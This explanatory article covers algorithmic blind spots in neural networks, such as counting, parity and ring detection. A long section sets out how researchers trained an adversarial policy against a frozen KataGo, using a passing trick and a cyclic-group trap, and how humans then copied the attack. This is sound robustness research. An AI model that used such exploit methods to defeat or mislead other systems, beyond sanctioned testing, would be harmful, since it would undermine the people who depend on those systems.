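# Algorithmic blind spots in neural networks: counting, cycles and connectivity

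## The tasks and how the networks compute

An algorithmic blind spot is a kind of input that is simple to describe but on which an otherwise strong neural network makes systematic errors. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Neural networks now beat professional players at the board game Go and prove new theorems, yet some of them fail at tasks that a program of a few lines solves without error.

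Twenty points can be linked in a single ring or in two separate rings of ten. In both arrangements, every point has exactly two neighbours, and following the links four steps in each direction from any point reveals the same chain of nine points. Yet only the single ring is connected, meaning that a path leads from every point to every other. The pair is well known in the theory of parallel computing. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) base part of their argument on the conjecture that many machines working in parallel, each with a small memory, need more rounds of communication to tell one ring from two as the rings grow.

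### Four tasks and their exact solutions

Counting means finding how many items of a given kind a list or a picture contains. Parity is whether the number of ones in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. In the programming language Python, both take a few lines:

```python
def count(items, wanted):
    total = 0
    for x in items:
        if x == wanted:
            total = total + 1
    return total

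def parity(bits):
    odd = 0
    for b in bits:
        odd = (odd + b) % 2      # flips at every one
    return odd                   # 1 means odd, 0 means even
```

The parity program needs only one bit of memory, but it must read every bit of the string, because changing any single bit changes the answer. A method that ignores one position is wrong on half of all strings.

The other two tasks concern graphs, that is, sets of points with links between some of them. Connectivity is whether a path joins two points in a graph or an image (in an image, adjacent pixels of the same colour count as linked). Cycle detection is deciding whether a graph contains a closed loop, a route that returns to its starting point without using any link twice. An open chain of ten points has no such loop, and one extra link between its ends creates one. Nearly the same program handles both tasks:

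```python
def connected(points, links, a, b):
    label = {p: p for p in points}     # each point gets its own label
    for p, q in links:
        old, new = label[p], label[q]
        for r in points:
            if label[r] == old:
                label[r] = new         # linked points now share a label
    return label[a] == label[b]

def has_cycle(points, links):
    label = {p: p for p in points}
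    for p, q in links:
        old, new = label[p], label[q]
        if old == new:
            return True                # this link closes a loop
        for r in points:
            if label[r] == old:
                label[r] = new
    return False
```

The first of these programs finishes with one label for all the points on the single ring of twenty, and with two labels on the two rings of ten.

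All four programs are loops, and a longer input takes more iterations. Working in parallel can reduce the number of steps that must happen one after another. For example, a thousand people with one bit each could find the parity of the whole string by pairing up. Each pair combines its two bits, then pairs of pairs combine their results, and after ten rounds one person has the answer. The total work hardly changes, but the number of sequential steps drops from a thousand to ten. That number still grows with the length of the string, but much more slowly.

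### How information moves through a network

A network consists of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists and passes them to the next. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the number of layers a signal passes through is the network's depth. Within a layer, the hardware can process all positions of the input at the same time. But each layer needs the previous layer's output, so the chain of dependent steps in a forward pass grows in proportion to the number of layers (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026).

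Convolutional networks suit inputs that form a grid, such as images or game boards. At every point of the grid, a convolutional layer uses the same weights to compute a new list of numbers from the lists at that point and its immediate neighbours. In a common design, these points form a three-by-three square, so information travels one step per layer. On a Go board, which is 19 points wide, information from one corner needs 18 such layers to reach the opposite corner. Following a line of connected stones can take even more layers because the line may wind, and two stones that sit close together on the board can be dozens of links apart along it.

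Designers have added faster routes for information to cross the board. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program built on a convolutional network. Wu gives the "limited perceptual radius" of convolution as the reason for adding a component called global pooling. It computes the average and maximum of certain values over the whole board and sends them to every point at once, but this summary doesn't show how those values are arranged. As long as the twenty points of the opening example look alike to the network, their average is the same whether they form one ring or two.

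Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, took a different route with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (in text, words or parts of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers. The length of that list is the embedding dimension, which was 512 in the original base model. From each token's list, an attention layer computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token i with the key of every token j, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one, and forms a weighted average of the values:

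output(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) · v(j), with a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σₗ exp(q(i)·k(l)/√d)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, the dot between q and k means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is the length of the queries and keys. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the word "bank", which enters the network as the same list of numbers whether the sentence is about a river or a vault. If most of the token's weight goes to "river", the resulting average reflects the river sense of "bank".

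Several such averages run side by side in each layer, and a small network then processes every position separately. Since an average ignores order, the network's designers add position information to each token at the input. Most language models restrict each token's average to that token and the tokens before it. An average with equal weights doesn't determine a count by itself, since three ones among ten tokens and thirty ones among a hundred both give 0.3.

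Recurrent networks read their input one item at a time, using each item and the previous state to compute a new state, which is a list of numbers. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points out that this state has a constant size in a conventional recurrent network, whereas a transformer's store of keys and values grows with the sequence. A state of constant size is enough to hold the single bit of the parity program.

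Vaswani and colleagues compare the three designs by how many steps in a layer must run one after another and how far a signal must travel between the two most distant positions. For an input of n items, the results are as follows.

| Design | Steps in sequence per layer | Longest route between two items |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution with a window of k items | constant | about n/k layers |
| Attention | constant | constant |
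| Recurrence | grows with n | grows with n |

Distance is an obstacle for convolution but not for attention, because each token can use information from any earlier token in a single layer. However, an attention layer can only average what the tokens held before that layer started, so a conclusion that depends on another conclusion generally has to be computed in the next layer.

Convolutional networks and transformers both do a fixed amount of sequential work in each forward pass. A network with thirty layers runs the same thirty layers whether a string has ten bits or ten thousand. The longer string adds parallel work but no sequential steps, while the loop in the parity program would go from ten turns to ten thousand. Language models can get more sequential steps by generating text, because they run one forward pass for each token and can read back what they have written. A chain of thought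 is intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. Halverson describes it as supplying a transformer with serial steps on demand.

### Go, and how a Go program chooses a move

Much of the evidence on blind spots comes from Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group, and each empty crossing next to a group is one of its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is normally safe for the rest of the game, because an enemy stone placed in either eye would have no liberties and the opponent cannot fill both eyes in one move.

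Judging a Go position therefore involves several of the tasks above. Connectivity determines which stones live or die together. Counting determines who wins a capturing race, in which two neighbouring groups each try to capture the other first. In the simplest kind of race, a group with four liberties loses to a group with five whoever moves next, and with four liberties each the player to move wins, so miscounting by one liberty can reverse the result. Cycle detection matters when a group forms a large ring, called a cyclic group. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) exploited this shape to defeat KataGo.

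The network inside a program such as KataGo takes a board position and has two main outputs. The policy output assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. Both improve through self-play, in which the program plays against itself. Training adjusts the value output to predict who won each game, and the policy output to match the moves that a look-ahead search rated best. KataGo started from random play, with no human games, and its main run produced about 4.2 million games in 19 days.

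The search itself is a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations, usually one position at a time. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree and at each point takes the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average estimate for the positions examined so far beyond that move, and P(c) is the move's probability from the policy output. N(c) is the number of times the search has gone through the move, and N is the total for all moves available at that point. The left-hand term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the right-hand term favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has hardly tried. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it and updates the averages. When the search ends, the program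 tends to play the move it has explored most.

Visits are the number of positions a Go program examines in this way before it moves. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's strongest network of late 2022 was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Search adds sequential steps that look further ahead in the game, but the network still evaluates each position in a single forward pass.

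KataGo's official networks were convolutional for most of the program's history, and the published attacks on it date from that period. According to the KataGo training site, the first official release with transformer support came out on 29 July 2026, and the strongest reliably rated network in the public training run is now a transformer.

### What it means for a network to fail

Saying that a network fails at a task can mean that no setting of its weights would produce the right answers, which is a claim about expressivity. Such claims need a stated input size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove limits of this kind for transformers in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They stress that their results concern exact solutions on large enough inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems on small ones. The inputs a network could handle despite such a limit can still be very large.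 In the pairing method for parity, for example, thirty rounds would cover about a billion bits.

Training may also fail to find good weights even when they exist. Whether it finds them from realistic data is a question of learnability, which a proof of expressivity does not answer. For example, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points and obtained almost perfect results on new graphs of the same type. The same networks got almost no graphs entirely right when the graphs consisted of two separate chains of ten points. They also prove that a simplified two-layer transformer has weights that solve every graph in which connected points are at most nine links apart, and a chain of ten points is nine links long. The proof does not cover the standard network directly, but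 it makes a lack of depth an unlikely explanation for the failure.

In everyday use, failure often means only that a network gives the right answer most of the time but not always. How serious this is depends on which inputs cause the errors. A network with 99% accuracy on a test may make scattered errors, or it may be wrong every time on one kind of input that makes up 1% of the test. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) distinguish average-case performance from worst-case performance, which is how a system does on the inputs it handles worst. Someone who can choose the inputs, such as an opponent in a game, will encounter the worst case far more often than an average suggests.

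Three views of blind spots follow from these distinctions. The first is that the architecture cannot compute the answer, because a fixed number of layers is too few for tasks whose required steps grow with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate, beyond what they prove, that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) extends a similar idea to practical problems such as sequential decision-making. If this view is right, more training data of any kind will not remove the failures, but a deeper or differently built network might.

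Another view is that the network learns a shortcut during training, a rule that gives right answers on typical data but is not the correct algorithm. In random graphs, for example, two points that each have many links are very likely to be connected, so a network can score well by checking the number of links without tracing a path. The remedy would then be to change the training examples. Both explanations can be true of the same network, which may lack the depth for very long inputs and rely on a shortcut for the rest.

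The third view is that the gaps close once models compute in steps. A single forward pass has limits, but on this view they do not carry over to a model that can write a chain of thought, because each further token adds sequential work. The remaining failures would then mostly be slips in carrying out a correct procedure, and they should become rarer as model size, training data and training compute grow.

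## How simple play beat superhuman Go programs

In late 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a small Go program that beat KataGo in almost every game but lost to human beginners. They call this program the adversary and its opponent, a copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and many amateurs and professionals had used it since 2019, apparently without finding the weakness.

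### Training against a frozen opponent

A program that trains by self-play meets only the kinds of position its own moves produce. Wang and colleagues instead froze KataGo's weights and trained the adversary on games against it, using only the positions where the adversary was to move. The adversary therefore learned what works against KataGo, which need not be good Go. The method assumes that an attacker can run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a working copy of the program can, but cannot read its weights.

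The adversary's search also differs from the one used in self-play, which takes the opponent's likely moves from the program's own network because the opponent is the same program. The adversary's search uses its own network only for its own turns, and takes KataGo's likely moves from KataGo's policy output. This takes little compute but is only an approximation, because KataGo normally searches before it moves. A more exact version runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, which multiplies the compute by KataGo's number of visits.

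The adversary's network started with random weights, and a player that moves at random almost never beats a strong program. The researchers therefore first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo, which KataGo's developers have kept available. Whenever the adversary won more than half of its games, they switched to a stronger version. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they raised KataGo's search in steps, from 2 visits per move to 131,072.

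Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip, or 14% of the estimated 15,881 days used to train the KataGo network it attacked. The share of training games was smaller, under 2% (about 1 million compared with 57 million), because games against a deeply searching KataGo take more computation to generate. A version of the adversary trained with about half as much computation, 7.6% of KataGo's, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary's network is also much smaller than KataGo's, with one forward pass taking about a fiftieth of the computation.

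### The passing trick

The first adversary found a simpler strategy, using only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. This adversary secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board and left a few stray stones in KataGo's area. When the adversary then passed, KataGo also passed and lost the game.

Two human players would have agreed that the stray stones were as good as captured and that KataGo had won easily. The computer rules used in these games remove stones only if their capture is certain, and an empty region that borders both colours counts for neither side, so a few stray stones were enough to cancel most of KataGo's territory. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games this way. In a sample of 250 games, its network predicted after its last stone that it would win by 135 points on average, although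 it was one pass away from losing by 86.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted whether this was a real exploit, since it works only under computer rules. The objection has some merit, but KataGo had trained on these rules, and the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-style play. The exploit matters less for two other reasons. First, it rarely works once KataGo searches even a little. With the more exact model of KataGo's replies, the adversary won 88% of games against 8 visits per move but only 8% against 16. Second, a hard-coded rule can block it. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

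The adversary's own network, though far smaller than KataGo's, evaluated the same positions accurately. It predicted a win rate of 98.6%, and the true figure was 98.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a neural network can evaluate such positions correctly. They suspect that KataGo misjudged them because they were too unlike anything in its self-play.

### A cyclic attack, move by move

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. About 40% of the way through training, it was winning by leading KataGo to build huge groups with few liberties, some of them rings but most not. This worked against KataGo without search, but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits of search. At this stage, one early version of KataGo became harder to beat than the strongest version. It played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some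 of these happened to save the group. From about halfway through training, the adversary mostly used rings, as in the cyclic attack.

A Go expert on the team described one game in detail. The adversary played White, and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White's opening moves were poor, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10.

At move 20, White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement this group was dead, meaning that Black could eventually capture it whatever White did. Elsewhere White played close to the edges and left the centre to Black. Black's stones came to form a closed chain, or cyclic group, around White's apparently dead stones.

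At move 74, White began a second encirclement, this time around the ring. It took more than 100 moves, which gave Black plenty of time to respond. The expert suspects that Black's strength in the area made White's moves there look safe to ignore. The ring ended up with white stones both inside and outside it. This is dangerous because White could now fill the liberties along both its inner and outer edges. The white stones inside only need to survive longer than the ring.

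Until White's move 189, Black could still have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The expert thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found it. After move 189, Black could not save the ring, and its loss decided the game, though play went on for another 109 moves.

In a typical loss to the adversary, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. That estimate collapses very late, often one move before the capture. In some games it swings back and forth before settling. The adversary's estimates for the same games change more slowly and are less extreme.

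The shape itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues took positions with a cyclic group and broke the ring by changing the colour of one or two stones, without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. David Wu, who created KataGo, had suggested that such networks misjudge groups that loop back on themselves, which are very rare in normal play. The adversary builds rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12 and wins only on those, which also fits this account.

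The attack tends to win or lose by a large margin. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ten sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, most by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it loses heavily if the ring escapes. Wang and colleagues looked at ten of the adversary's losses, and in every one it had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them it had a chance to capture the ring but played elsewhere.

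### What more search changes

Even if the network misjudges a position, looking further ahead might reveal the capture. Wang and colleagues kept the adversary at 600 visits per move and tested it against KataGo at several levels of search. The results below are for KataGo without the patch against passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
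| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The patched version did about as badly, losing every game without search and 95.7% at 4,096 visits. With only 50 games at each of the two highest levels, the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the drop from 97% is too large to be. More search helps KataGo, but very slowly. The adversary still won most games when visits increased more than 2,000-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million.

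The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo's search ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. More search helped in these positions, but the games came from an earlier adversary that had trained against no more than 256 visits, so it may not be a workable defence against later ones.

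The fully trained adversary sets deeper traps than the earlier one. In a sample of 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo made its decisive mistake an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier adversary's wins against lighter search. The two extra moves matter a great deal because each one multiplies the number of possible continuations. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

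This is consistent with how the search works. Once the search reaches the capture, the stones come off the board and the network no longer has to estimate whether the ring is safe. Before that point, the search averages the network's evaluations, and if these are wrong throughout the sequence, adding more of them will not correct the average. The search may also barely explore the move that would save the ring if the policy output gives that move a low probability.

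### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, on two other open-source programs at settings that they estimate to be superhuman. With no further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which suggests that the weakness is not unique to KataGo. Gleave and colleagues think that the best human players would struggle to win 1%. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted the moves that KataGo would make, and its opponents often made different ones.

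Human play suggests that these programs are more vulnerable than those percentages indicate. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without computer help. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. On the online Go server KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest bot available there at the time. Other players have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

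Pelrine also won games in which JBXKata005 started with a handicap of three, five or nine extra stones on the board. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with a nine-stone advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or computer. In the nine-stone game, a ring of the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's small inner group from the start. By move 141 Pelrine had encircled that ring, but with so many gaps that the bot could easily have saved it. The bot failed to do so and resigned at move 227.

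The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays badly against people. A member of the team who was a novice at Go beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. In a month on KGS, it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Its search in those games treated human opponents as if they were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of them would have helped much. These losses rule out the possibility that the team had simply trained a stronger Go program.

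In separate work, a team at DeepMind trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo largely follows. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 65% of games when AlphaZero used 800 visits, a level they place between a strong professional and slightly superhuman. Gleave and colleagues take the two results together as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. That may be right, but these programs all combine self-play with a convolutional network, so we can't tell from a failure they all share which of the two is responsible. Tseng and colleagues later built a Go program on a transformer to find out.

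### What "superhuman" means in 2026

Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of their version of KataGo through a chain of comparisons, without playing it against top professionals. The chain starts from ELF OpenGo's record of 20 wins in 20 games against four professionals in the world's top 30. By this estimate, KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move. The chain assumes that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will also beat the third. This assumption is sensible for ordinary opponents but fails for the adversary.

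A more direct comparison came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in a best-of-three match in Seoul. Shin received a two-stone handicap in every game, which 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, values at an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning before the first move. The time limits also favoured Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), an article from a Guangzhou newspaper, he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns.

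Shin nevertheless lost the opening game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo). Shin won the second game by 4.5 points on 19 July and the third by 11.5 points on 21 July. KataGo recovered about three quarters of the handicap in the second game and over a third in the last.

By these accounts, Shin won with ordinary good play rather than the cyclic attack. In the second game, Shin chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that filled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin then tried to protect the lead, but said afterwards that the game had seemed lost at one point in the middle. The third game had no major battle, and 观察者网 describes a contest over territory that Shin settled with an attack beginning at move 80. According to the Guangzhou article, the best humans avoid fighting Go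 programs because a program that starts a fight almost certainly has a strong follow-up.

Pelrine beat KataGo without a handicap years before Shin did, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published that September, described Shin as the first human to defeat it. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) more narrowly described Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap.

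In 2026, KataGo's ordinary play is still superhuman, but its margin over the best human is limited. With two extra stones and much more time, Shin could win two games out of three. Pelrine, a much weaker amateur, used the blind spot to beat a KataGo bot even after giving it nine stones. The two results are not directly comparable, because the versions and settings differed and KataGo's developers have trained it on cyclic positions since December 2022. But no plausible difference in settings explains a gap of eleven stones in Pelrine's favour.

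A month after the match, Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that the best Go programs can now be beaten. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese online report, his method is to pretend to be an extremely weak player. Ke explained that researchers had used very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found they could do the same. They play chaotic moves, and the program follows along and gradually loses, even when it has nine extra stones. Ke called this exploiting a bug and said it would have been enough to beat AlphaGo.

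Ke was probably describing Wang and colleagues' results, since the nine stones and the weak attacking programs match them closely and the report mentions no new games. The claim about AlphaGo is hard to check because DeepMind never released the program. Ke's description also makes the attack sound easier than it is. Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of crude play against KataGo, including random legal moves, moves along the edge of the board and copying KataGo's moves in mirror image. None worked well once KataGo used even four visits per move.

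## The view that architecture sets the limit: counting and parity

We cannot tell from the games against KataGo whether its network was unable to judge rings correctly or had merely not learned to. For counting and parity, researchers can study the first possibility without training a network, because a proof can cover every setting of the weights. The best-known proofs concern the transformer and start from the fact that attention takes averages.

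### How an average dilutes one symbol

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that changing one symbol in a long input hardly changes a transformer's output. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the weights and position information stay within fixed bounds however long the input gets, and that the processing between attention steps never magnifies a small difference by more than a fixed factor.

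1. Because the queries and keys have a limited size, every attention score lies between −A and A for some fixed number A.
2. A token gets the largest possible weight when its own score is A and all the others are −A. Among n tokens, that weight is e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)·e^(−A)), which shrinks in proportion to 1/n as n grows.
3. Now change one symbol. The list of numbers at that position may change a great deal, but the change reaches every other position only through an average in which the symbol has a weight of about 1/n.
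4. In the next layer, each position again receives the large change with a weight of about 1/n. It also receives the small changes from all the other positions, and their average is no larger than about 1/n either. The same holds in each further layer, and there is only a fixed number of them.
5. The network reads its answer from an end marker, which is not the symbol that changed. Its final list of numbers has therefore moved by about 1/n, but flipping any bit flips the parity. The network must give opposite answers to two nearly identical lists.

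When all scores are equal, flipping one bit can move the average from 0.5 to 0.6 in a string of 10 bits, but only from 0.500 to 0.501 in a string of 1,000. Unequal scores can increase a token's weight, but only by a limited factor. With A = 1, a single token can have a weight of up to 0.45 among 10 tokens, but no more than 0.0073 among 1,000.

A later layer can enlarge the difference, but only by a fixed factor. If that factor is 1,000, a flipped bit has its full effect in a string of 1,000 bits, but only a thousandth of that effect in a string of a million. For any fixed weights, the probabilities that the network assigns to "odd" and "even" therefore approach those of a guess as strings get longer.

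This limits confidence but not accuracy, since a probability of 50.001% for the right answer still counts as right. Hahn notes that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory. The paper does prove such a limit for a simplified transformer with hard attention, which replaces each average with the single highest-scoring position. Fixing a small share of the input symbols can then draw all of the attention to them, so that the output depends on only a few of the remaining symbols, however many there are. The network can then do no better than chance on the parity of all the remaining symbols.

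Newer results give exact limits for a single layer in terms of its attention heads, the averages it computes in parallel. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that one layer with k heads and no further processing can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, even with unlimited embedding dimension and precision.

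The proof of the limit starts with the output of each head, which is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums of terms that each depend on at most one bit. Multiplying out the k heads' fractions turns the network's decision into the sign of one long expression. Every term in this expression is a product of k factors, so it leaves out at least one of the k + 1 bits. The next step is to add up the expression over all possible strings, with a plus sign for even strings and a minus sign for odd ones. For each term, the strings form pairs that differ only in the missing bit, and the two contributions cancel, so the total is zero. If the network computed parity correctly, the total would be positive, which is a contradiction.

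Adding a small network after the attention layer, as real transformers do, raises the limit but does not remove it. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) analyses a simple one-layer model with h units in this network. As the number of ones rises from 0 to n, the attention output moves along a straight line, and the correct parity flips at every step. Each unit can bend the network's output only once along that line, so no exact solution exists when n exceeds h + 1.

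*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at all lengths, whatever its weights, precision or position information. The proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of bits in a random string that would each change the answer if flipped alone. For parity this is all n bits, but for a single layer it can grow only about as fast as the square root of n, apart from logarithmic factors. One layer can decide whether ones are in the majority, a task whose average sensitivity is about 25 at 1,000 bits, because flipping one bit changes the answer only when the numbers of ones and zeros are almost equal.

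### Counting more symbols than there are dimensions

Parity involves only two symbols, and a larger set of symbols creates a separate difficulty. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) study the task of counting how often the last token of a sequence occurs in the whole sequence. For A A B A C C D A, the answer is 4. They relate the task's difficulty to the sequence length n, the embedding dimension d and the vocabulary size m (the number of possible symbols).

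If d is at least m, every symbol can have an entry of its own. With four symbols in four dimensions, a suitable choice is

A = (1, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0, 0), C = (0, 0, 1, 0), D = (0, 0, 0, 1).

A head that gives all eight tokens equal weight produces the average (0.5, 0.125, 0.25, 0.125), which gives each symbol's share of the sequence. The small network after the attention layer then picks out the entry for the last token, here 0.5 for A. To turn this share into a count of 4, the network also needs position information that gives the sequence length, here eight tokens. Yehudai and colleagues call this the histogram solution, and it needs only one layer with one head.

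In two dimensions, the four symbols have to share. They might point in the four compass directions:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0), D = (0, −1).

The same sequence now adds up to (2, 0), because the two Cs cancel two of the four As. Reading off the amount in A's direction gives 2 instead of 4. The sequence A B B B D D D A also has eight tokens and adds up to (2, 0), but it contains only two As. The two sequences have the same average, so no later step in the network can recover both counts from it.

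Other arrangements avoid exact ties but not the overlap. Among any four directions in a plane, at least two have an overlap of 0.58 or more, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. If a sequence has four tokens of each of the two symbols with those directions, the histogram reading is wrong by at least 2.3. In general, Yehudai and colleagues prove that once m is at least 2d, the error on some inputs is at least of order √n. An irregular arrangement could still give every combination of counts its own average, but the averages would lie very close together. Eight tokens can divide among four symbols in 165 ways and a hundred tokens in 176,851 ways, all with averages in the same small region of the plane, so separating them takes large weights and many digits of precision.

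A transformer can also avoid the crowding by having the last token give high attention scores only to copies of itself. If there are four copies, each gets a weight of about 1/4, and the network inverts this weight to get the count. This works with far fewer dimensions than symbols, since d only has to exceed the logarithm of m, but it becomes harder as the input grows. The weights 1/999 and 1/1,000 differ by only about one millionth, and the small network that inverts the weight needs a number of units proportional to n. The attention scores must also grow with the logarithm of n, or the many tokens that do not match will together outweigh the few that do.

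Yehudai and colleagues then prove a limit for transformers of any depth, whatever counting method they use. If m symbols are represented by points within a distance R of the origin in d dimensions, the two closest are at most 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1) apart. Suppose one sequence contains N copies of one of these two symbols, another contains N copies of the other, and both end with the same token. The correct counts differ by N although the inputs are almost the same, so a network that cannot magnify small differences enough must get at least one count badly wrong.

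However, this general limit takes effect only when d is far below m. Two points within a distance R of the origin are at most 2R apart, so the formula adds to this bound only when m is greater than 2^d. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that means fewer than 16 dimensions, while language models have hundreds or thousands. The threshold at d = m is therefore a property of the histogram solution, not of transformers in general.

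A stricter limit applies to the harder task of stating how often the most frequent token occurs. A single layer with h heads and p bits of precision can do this only if d·h·p is at least proportional to the smaller of m and n. Suppose the first half of a sequence lists one set of tokens and the second half lists another. Some token occurs twice only if the sets overlap. Detecting an overlap requires a lot of information about the first half, all of which has to pass through the averages. This limit holds for weights of any size, but the proof doesn't extend to several layers, because each layer then passes on a separate list of numbers for every token.

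The experiments fit crowding better than a hard limit. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on sequences of 50 to 200 tokens, with vocabularies of 16 to 512 symbols. The error rose with vocabulary size until the networks did no better than guessing n/m for every symbol. Networks with more dimensions, or with more layers and heads, failed at larger vocabularies but declined in the same way. The paper's abstract describes a sharp transition at d = m, but its results section describes a steady decline that ends in complete failure only well past that point. Difficulty in learning may also explain part of the decline, because the amount of training data did not increase with vocabulary size.

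They also tested four language models with 2 to 4 billion weights, asking for an immediate answer. Errors grew with the length of the list, but much less in the two models whose training had concentrated on code, mathematics or synthetic logic data. The paper attributes the remaining errors to the architecture. However, the lists held at most 30 numbers and at most eight distinct values, and these models have thousands of dimensions, so crowding in the embedding is an unlikely cause. The large difference between the models also suggests that training matters a great deal.

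### Transformers that do compute parity

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives explicit weights for a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly at every input length. The transformer looks up the position whose number equals the count of ones and checks whether that position is odd or even.

The first layer averages the whole string, which gives every position the value k/n, where k is the number of ones and n is the number of tokens, including a start marker. The position encoding also gives each position i the value i/n. A small network compares the two values and outputs 1/n if i equals k, and 0 otherwise. In a string with three ones, only position 3 gets a value above zero. The second layer has two heads, one with larger weights on odd positions and the other on even positions. The difference between their averages is positive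 if k is odd and negative if k is even.

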